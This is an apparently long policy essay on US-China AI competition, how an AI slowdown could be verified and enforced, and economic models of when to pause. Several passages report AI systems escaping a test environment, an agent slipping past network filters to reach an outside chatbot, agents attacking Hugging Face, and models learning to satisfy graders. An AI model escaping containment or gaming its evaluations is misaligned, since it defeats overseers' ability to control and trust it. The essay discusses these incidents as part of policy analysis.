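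Chip purchases should help show whether China lacks ambition or supply, but the reports conflict. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. In November Bessent said there had been few orders, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. The accounts may describe different months, and Bessent had an interest in playing down the sales while defending the policy that allows them. If he is right, China is passing up the best chips it can legally buy, which a country racing to AGI probably wouldn't do. It could still make sense for a country that expects a long contest and fears that Washington will cut off its supply.

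Chinese safety rules are stricter than American ones in some respects. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, wrote in Time in 2025 that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. He also quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. An official AI safety framework, first published in 2024, lists loss of human control over advanced AI as a risk.

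These rules show that Beijing is willing to make its companies wait. But the 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and the most dangerous stage may come before release. And a lot of the required testing concerns political content. The rules are decent evidence that China could enforce a slowdown at home, but much weaker evidence that it wants to.

The Chinese government is probably not racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense. This weakens the American case for racing, because one of its premises is that the rival will press on toward AGI whatever happens. But China still might not slow down if the United States did. A government that wants better AI for its factories and hospitals has no particular reason to stop improving its models when a competitor pauses, and it might even welcome the chance to take the lead.

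### A deal that leaves China in second place

In October, Goldstein and Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and should offer to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual slowdown. The obvious tools for throttling would be tighter controls on chips and on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

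An example with made-up numbers illustrates why it would be hard to persuade China to accept second place. Suppose China values being level with or ahead of the United States at 1, being permanently behind at 0.5, and catastrophe at 0. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe that China sees without a deal, and *q* its chance of catching up. Refusing a deal is worth (1 − *d*)(0.5 + 0.5*q*). A deal that halves the risk but keeps China permanently behind is worth 0.5(1 − *d*/2). The last column covers a deal that leaves China an even chance of catching up.

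| Risk China sees without a deal | China accepts permanent second place if its chance of catching up is below | China accepts a deal with an even chance if that figure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 52% |
| 20% | 13% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | any chance |

In the middle row, if China thinks it has a 40% chance of catching up, it would refuse an agreement that kept it in second place. If throttling cut that chance to 10%, it would accept, which is how Goldstein and Salib's threat could work.

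The threat could also backfire. If throttling convinces China that the United States will use its lead to keep it down, being behind looks worse. If the value China places on being behind drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of catching up above which it refuses falls from 13% to about 5%, so it would refuse even with a 10% chance. A deal that left China an even chance would succeed at either value, without any threat. But the United States would have to accept a real possibility of losing its lead, and its current government shows no sign of being willing to.

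China's nuclear record partly supports Goldstein and Salib, since China refused limits on warheads while it was far behind. But it also stopped testing after conducting less than a twentieth as many nuclear tests as the United States. China could tolerate second place in nuclear weapons because a small arsenal can still deter, and second place in AI would also be tolerable unless the leading country could dominate the others.

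### Would threats bring China to the table?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China hasn't agreed to slow down. That isn't a fair test of the proposal, because Washington never promised to lift the restrictions in return for restraint. A threat gives a government a reason to comply only if it believes complying will end the pressure. In their September AI talks, the two sides didn't discuss chip controls, so they couldn't trade relief from them for a slowdown.

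The talks also continued under US pressure. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened chip controls, including controls on chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers. Xi met Trump anyway and called for coordination on AI risks. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained open. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test how much strain the détente could take.

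Trade offers a clearer example of coercion. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The two countries later reached a truce and extended it in September 2026, but Washington was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to normal. Threats led to an agreement, but only after China had found leverage of its own. China would probably look for leverage again if the United States began to hold back Chinese AI.

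Pressure on other issues may also damage cooperation on AI, as it has in arms control. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is direct evidence from only one unnamed person, but it fits Singer's explanation of the Foreign Ministry's response. Someone who thinks arms control helped the Soviet Union lose will distrust an American offer of restraint, and would distrust it more if it came with a threat.

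Threats are therefore most likely to work if the United States makes them privately, ties them to specific terms and offers China a future better than permanent second place. When Washington justifies controls as a way to stay ahead, as Bessent does, it mostly confirms what Beijing already believes.

### Could Beijing change its mind?

Singer thinks China may well stop rejecting pacing as its companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The table above gives this view some support. If the risk China sees rises from 2% to 50%, it goes from refusing almost any deal that fixes it in second place to accepting one even when it has close to an even chance of catching up. No plausible amount of throttling changes the result as much.

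His prediction may be testable soon. China lags by four to seven months, so between November 2026 and February 2027 Chinese companies should have models as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, or somewhat later if OpenAI's unreleased models were further ahead. If Chinese developers then report similar incidents, Singer's view becomes more likely. A lack of reports would be harder to interpret, since few Chinese companies publish safety tests and officials may not want to pass on bad news.

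Even alarmed companies might not change their government's policy. American developers saw dangerous behavior in their own models and asked for a slowdown, and Trump turned them down. Beijing has more control over its companies than Washington does, so it could act faster once persuaded. But a company head would have to persuade a small number of officials who also hear about the economic benefits of AI.

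Opponents argue that talks mostly give China time to catch up. That is a good reason not to slow down while negotiations drag on, since a year at half speed would use up six months of the American lead. But talks alone don't reduce the lead if development continues at full speed. The other danger is that American negotiators would give up chip controls in return for vague promises. Keeping those controls out of the September talks avoided that danger, but it also excluded the one thing China had openly asked for in 2024.

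MacCarthy's *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests that the two countries start by exchanging information about AI risks and how to reduce them, without expecting an agreement yet. The two governments have begun to do something close to this. Exchanging information might bring about the change Singer expects sooner, because Chinese officials could learn from American incidents without waiting for their own. But it can't show whether China would make a real sacrifice.

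A small conditional offer could test whether China would slow down too. The United States might propose that after any serious incident, developers in both countries delay their next large training run by a month while they investigate. If the rule took effect only once China agreed, the United States would lose nothing if China refused, and acceptance would be better evidence than any statement so far. In the worst case, China would accept and cheat, and American companies would lose about a month of their lead each time. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

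## Could a slowdown be verified and enforced?

Even if China accepted a joint delay, it or American companies could cheat. To withstand cheating, a limit needs something measurable to restrict, a way to check compliance, detection before a violator gains much, and a response that makes cheating unattractive.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Let *p* be the chance of catching a violator, *L* the penalty, and *G* what the violator gains if it escapes. Cheating doesn't pay when

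*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

| Chance of detection | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 25% | 3 times the gain |
| 50% | the gain |
| 75% | a third of the gain |
| 90% | a ninth of the gain |

When detection is poor, small improvements greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 25% cuts that penalty by two-thirds. The penalty needed also depends on how much a government would gain by cheating. In a stag hunt, a government that trusts its rival to comply gains nothing by cheating.

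The formula assumes the penalty still hurts when it arrives. Sanctions won't hurt a country that already has an AI that can dominate every other country. Suppose a cheater needs 12 months of secret work to build one, inspectors need five months to notice, and governments need another five to respond. They stop the project with two months to spare. If AI doubles the speed of the secret research, the cheater finishes in six months and the response comes four months too late.

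### Methods of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing is what its owner claims and that nobody is running a large undeclared project. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The table includes most of the paper's methods, as well as evaluators inside companies.

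| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting data centers | Large sites, and chips missing from declared ones | Small hidden clusters, and what the chips are computing | Partly. Satellites can spot big sites, but there is no international register of chips. |
| Monitoring power use | Whether a declared site is doing more work than its owner reports | What the extra work is | Meters exist, but the analysis needs more research. |
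| Security features in chips | Which programs a chip has run | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them. |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the owner's report | Sites without the devices | Not yet in a form that rivals could trust. |
| Evaluators inside companies | Broken safety rules, and changes to training | Work that the company hides from them | Yes, at Anthropic. |
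| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects that need only a few loyal people | Yes, though legal protection varies. |

Inspectors can use power monitoring to check whether a company has reported all its computing. The company reports the programs it ran, and inspectors rerun random samples on computers that both sides trust. They then estimate how much computing all the reported work required and compare that with the electricity the site used. If the reported work accounts for 80% of a data center's capacity but the power meter reading implies 95%, the company has to explain the difference.

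Features built into chips could leave the smallest margin of error, but each country would have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't added a back door, and governments might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Inspectors could also attach power sensors and devices that read network traffic to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, cheaters could get around every method that relies on chips or attached devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade checks, so a method that works on a company may fail against a government.

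Whistleblower programs need no new technology. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within a year is 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. AI that automates research weakens this method because a secret project then needs fewer people. A state can also make reports less likely by picking loyal staff and threatening their families.

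Combining detection methods helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have a 20% chance of exposing a violation, together they have a 49% chance. Three more methods with the same 20% chance would raise the total to 74%. The penalty needed to deter a violation would then fall from slightly more than the violator's gain to about a third of it.

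### Why limits on training computation weaken

The simplest thing to limit is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they require physical chips and a regulator can set the limit before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

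The next table shows what that means for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. It assumes that the developer trains for three months on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, and that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| When the developer trains the model | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
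| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

After two years the project no longer needs the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. A regulator could cut the limit to a sixth every year, but each cut would subject more universities and small companies to it.

Some frontier models may already be below the computation limits people have in mind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 classifies models above that threshold as frontier models, though a developer needs only one such model to be covered by the law. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's statement really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. A reply pointed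 out that Anthropic's very strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

The statement is a serious problem for limits on single training runs, but less so for limits on a company's total research computing. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it for experiments as well as for the final run.

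### What else could a rule limit?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving AI capabilities. The company would log each job's purpose and chip-hours, and an independent auditor would check the log. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capabilities research from about two-thirds of its computing power to a fifth and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

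They also concede that basic audits couldn't withstand the pressure to cheat, though they think stronger ones could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 H100 chips, that is 6,000 chips. On the assumptions above, those chips would need 16 months to train today's 10^26 model, but less than three months if the company started a year from now. So an error that looks tolerable when the rule takes effect could let a company hide a dangerous project a year later.

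Enforcing a slowdown also requires deciding what counts as capabilities research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that it is better to count some harmless work than to miss work that speeds up AI, because companies will relabel whatever they can. A rule that counted everything would be the hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research.

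OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a limit based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go past a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan likes the measure as a research tool, but it doesn't capture what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could get around the limit. For example, they could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly.

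A rule could also limit models' capabilities by blocking any model that tests show to be dangerously capable and that lacks matching safeguards. This addresses the danger directly, and efficiency gains don't weaken it. But it works only if the tests are accurate, and the experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that training can teach a model to behave in ways that seem likely to satisfy a grader. The tests also come after at least some of the training, when a violator may already have a dangerous model.

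### Slowing down within one country

Amodei's plan from September has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Supervisors who work inside large banks are a precedent for this. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent they could verify it. Checking any promise made in the second and third steps would depend on the evaluators.

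On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarizes the main provisions:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing:** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
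- **Evaluators:** Outsiders would work inside the companies, as in the September plan.
- **A speed limit:** Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing because it rewards companies for making models safer.

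Parekh describes the power to block training as close to requiring a license to train, and thinks it is the essay's most far-reaching idea. This power would also give the law a real penalty, since a company that lost permission to train would fall behind within months.

The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model for capabilities research, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). If a company builds a new frontier model every four months, the wait would cover half to three-quarters of each model's time as the company's best. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, about an eighth of those four months. In both cases the company can keep using its previous model, so the wait slows AI-driven research without stopping it.

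Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 staff toward safety work. Amodei called six weeks very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is a small part of the year or two he wants for alignment research.

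OpenAI provides the best evidence of what a company can do alone, because it has stopped work on its strongest models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on August 18, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. That pause covered some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. A second pause began after an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filters on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the training run involved, but kept its products running.

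The second pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It lost about 25 days of at least some frontier work to the two pauses, yet in November it roughly tied Anthropic for the lead. A company can evidently pause briefly without losing much ground. This doesn't show whether a company would accept a long pause, and the public knows about these two mainly because OpenAI chose to announce them.

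US antitrust law could prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to train fewer models or release them later could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law, or it could require a slowdown by law, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

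So far the US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

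*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties for missing these dates, so *L* in the condition above is little more than embarrassment. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development. It could still make a later limit easier to enforce, since by then the companies would have auditors who know their systems. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump could veto a stricter law.

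### A treaty that would halt the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size Kaplan mentions. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could also visit suspicious sites, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers.

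These limits are so low because the treaty is meant to catch secret projects as well as big companies. On the earlier assumptions, 16 H100 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, after two years the same chips could do in one year what takes 7 × 10^24 operations today. The treaty therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to check.

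That ban may be the hardest part to verify. A data center needs electricity and chips, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a small machine. MIRI would rely on legal prohibitions and on monitoring people as well as hardware. If a country broke the rules and ignored lesser penalties, other members could sabotage or destroy its AI facilities. MIRI accepts that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

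Nuclear arms control gives some grounds for hope that a slowdown could be verified. Advanced AI chips, like plutonium, are hard to make, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material and aims to notice within about a month if a country diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability shrinks sixfold every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not, and a stolen model is far easier to copy than a bomb. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret nuclear program in the 1980s because they mostly visited the sites it had declared. Governments gave them wider powers only after the 1991 Gulf War had exposed the program.

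The chemical weapons ban is a closer match in one way, because its inspectors have to check ordinary factories without revealing trade secrets. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none has ever done so. A treaty can survive failures like these when the weapon doesn't let a violator dominate everyone else. If superintelligence did let a violator do that, one undetected project could defeat MIRI's treaty. Governments also gave up chemical weapons partly because they had little use for them, whereas AI is very valuable to the countries that would have to limit it.

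### Would enforcement concentrate power?

An agency that can stop any training run has a lot of control over who gets advanced AI. It could protect favored companies, or exempt its own government's projects while holding back everyone else's. A chip that reports what it is running could help a government spy on its citizens, and anyone who can switch off a chip remotely has power over the people who depend on it. People who fear a dictatorship built on AI therefore have reason to worry about some of the tools for preventing a race.

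To limit this risk, Baker and colleagues would restrict monitoring to very large computing projects and use methods that confirm compliance without revealing a company's code or data. If a device can both monitor and disable chips, they would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they block models, so that they can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable for harm, which would leave some power outside the federal agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

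Westover and Sheffield's definition lets companies use computing power to serve outside customers, partly because wide access spreads power and knowledge of what models can do. Without enforcement, a race could leave one government or company with far more power than a regulator would have.

These replies work well for a law that covers a handful of companies, since courts and legislatures can oversee its regulator, but they are weaker for MIRI's treaty. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly half a million dollars, which a small company can afford, so inspectors would need the power to look for them almost anywhere. They would also have to watch researchers who own no large computers. If efficiency kept improving despite the ban on research, governments would have to extend that surveillance to ever smaller machines.

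## Which mistake is worse, racing wrongly or restraining wrongly?

Whether or not a government builds the means to slow AI down, it may later learn that it misjudged the danger. Racing wrongly means hurrying when the danger was real and more time would have helped. Restraining wrongly means delaying when AI was safe, or when the delay let a rival win.

| Error | What we lose | Can we get it back? |
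|---|---|---|
| Racing wrongly, and losing control | Human control of the future, perhaps all human lives | No |
| Racing wrongly, and causing a war or disaster that humanity survives | Many lives, and years of rebuilding | Partly |
| Restraining when AI was safe | Years of growth and better medicine | Mostly, but not for people who die while waiting |
| Restraining while a rival pulls ahead | Wealth, influence and military strength | Yes if the rival's lead is short-lived, perhaps never if the rival can dominate everyone else |

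### The 1% rule

Suppose a needless delay costs *C*, an avoidable catastrophe costs *X*, and *p* is the probability that racing causes a catastrophe that delay would have prevented. Racing then costs *p* × *X* on average, and restraint costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Restraint is better when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *X*).

The threshold is 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

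The right number for *p* is the risk that a delay would remove, not the total risk. If the total risk is 20% and a delay would remove a tenth of it, *p* is 2%. If the delay would remove none of it, *p* is zero, however high the total. Carlsmith similarly criticizes people who consider restraint worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk would fall. *C* grows with the length of the delay, so we have to apply the rule again to each extra year.

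On the other hand, *p* covers more than misaligned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If these were independent and each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be 14%. A delay might prevent some of them but not others.

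### When restraint is also irreversible

The rule treats delay as something we can recover from. That is wrong if a rival uses the delay to gain permanent control. Let *q* be the amount by which restraint raises the probability of lasting domination by an authoritarian rival, and let *R* be the loss if that happens. Restraint is now better when

*p* > (*C* + *qR*)/(*C* + *X*).

The table shows this threshold when *C* is 1 and *X* is 99.

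| Added chance of domination (*q*) | Threshold if *R* = 20 | Threshold if *R* = 50 | Threshold if *R* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 7% | 16% | 31% |

If domination would be as bad as the catastrophe, the losses from delay hardly matter, and the choice depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*. Nobody has a track record from which to estimate either. Anyone who uses the 1% rule assumes that *q* is zero. That assumption is reasonable for a one-month safety test, but not for a year-long halt by a country whose lead is four to seven months.

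*q* could also be negative. If racing provokes a rival to race, or produces a powerful model that the rival then steals, restraint makes domination less likely. But Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit that there may be a real trade-off. He doubts that we can ignore permanent authoritarianism on either factual or ethical grounds.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have tried to put a value on *C*. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by *g* = 10% for each year that people run it, with a *δ* = 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones made up both figures. People should keep running it until

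*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

With the figures above, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and they should never start.

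Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
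| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can only improve a life so much. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people are then risking years of life to gain years of life.

These figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

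### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. If people have 40 years left on average and aligned superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it would give them only 60 years, the limit is 33%.

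As in Jones's model, the alternative here is never to build it. Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)),

or no delay if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50%, people should wait about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about four if it halves every year. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should go ahead immediately, because too many of them would die before waiting made much difference.

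Other assumptions shift these dates. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the nine-year wait grows to 11 years, because the centuries they might gain count for less. A better quality of life after superintelligence shortens the wait slightly. Giving priority to the worst-off probably shortens it too, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time left.

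In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. That is a fair description of some of its results, but not of the nine-year delay, which is far longer than anything Amodei has asked for. The results also depend heavily on a death rate of 2.5% a year, which Bostrom gets by dividing one by 40. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%.

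Carlsmith also objects to leaving out future generations. For them, waiting is dangerous because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could end civilization first. He puts that risk at roughly 0.1% a year. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to all three rates, with a starting risk of 50%. In the last row we assume that superintelligence would remove the other dangers entirely.

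| Whose interests count | Yearly risk while waiting | Best delay if AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk that remains by then | Best delay if AI risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now (Bostrom's rate) | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% | 4 years |
| People alive now (Carlsmith's rate) | 0.75% | 20 years | 6% | 6 years |
| Humanity's long-term future | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 8 years |

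Carlsmith's death rate is better for short delays but too low for a 20-year wait, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. The case for the longest delays also depends on safety research keeping up its pace for decades, which is unlikely. Carlsmith concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

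Caring about future generations therefore favors a longer wait, but still allows for some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept more risk.

Jones's results can seem to contradict this. When he puts more weight on the future, with *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does. It rises because in his model, turning AI down means losing the longer lives forever. A society that only waits ten years can still have them afterwards.

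Bostrom would put the pause late. He wants developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then hold it back for some months or a few years while researchers study it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety work to go fastest at that point. But his plan assumes that developers can keep such a system contained, and agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. In the main scenario of Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 12-month pause works best earlier than Bostrom proposes, as soon as AI can fully automate software engineering.

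### Learning by waiting or by using

Jones assumes that we know how large the risk is, and so do the Bostrom results above. Bostrom also has a version in which developers start out unsure of the risk and learn about it from safety tests. They should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology when nobody knows whether it will turn out to be disastrous. Each sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds

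*μ* × *λ* × *η* × the long-run loss.

Here *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, so a sector's risk of being stuck in a disaster starts at 0.5% a year. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ* slightly, to about 8% after 20 years.

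If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one grows by 3.8%, the economy should take almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay loses little compared with the much larger benefits still to come. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Companies will adopt too fast in any case if other people bear part of the damage.

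The disasters in this model, such as disinformation and unemployment, reduce output without ending it, so the 40 and 60 years aren't estimates for AGI. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may discover some harms only by using the technology, in which case faster adoption can be better.

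Suppose the harm would be four times the benefit, and the next period counts 90% as much as this one. A regulator who expects to learn nothing should allow the technology if the chance of harm is below 25%. If using it fully would reveal the harm, and society could then stop using it, the limit rises to 39% by Gans's reasoning. If society couldn't stop, full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is below 15%.

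For AI, this is a good argument for using models whose worst failures we could survive and correct. Investigators learned a lot from the Hugging Face attack, and everyone was still able to respond. But the argument does not justify building a superintelligence to test whether we can control it.

### Build the brakes first

A government can build the ability to stop and decide later, when it knows more, whether to use it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for roughly this, and Carlsmith considers the case for it quite strong. He thinks that if people admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, but oppose building the ability to do so, they are in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die".

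To see what the option is worth, suppose racing has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100. Restraint would prevent the catastrophe but bring a loss of 10, which includes the danger that a rival wins. Suppose also that evidence will arrive in time to stop, but will give a false alarm in 10% of the cases where AI is safe.

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Restrain now | 10 |
| Race with no way to stop | 5 |
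| Build brakes, if the evidence reveals 30% of real dangers | 4.6 |
| Build brakes, if the evidence reveals 80% of real dangers | 2.4 |

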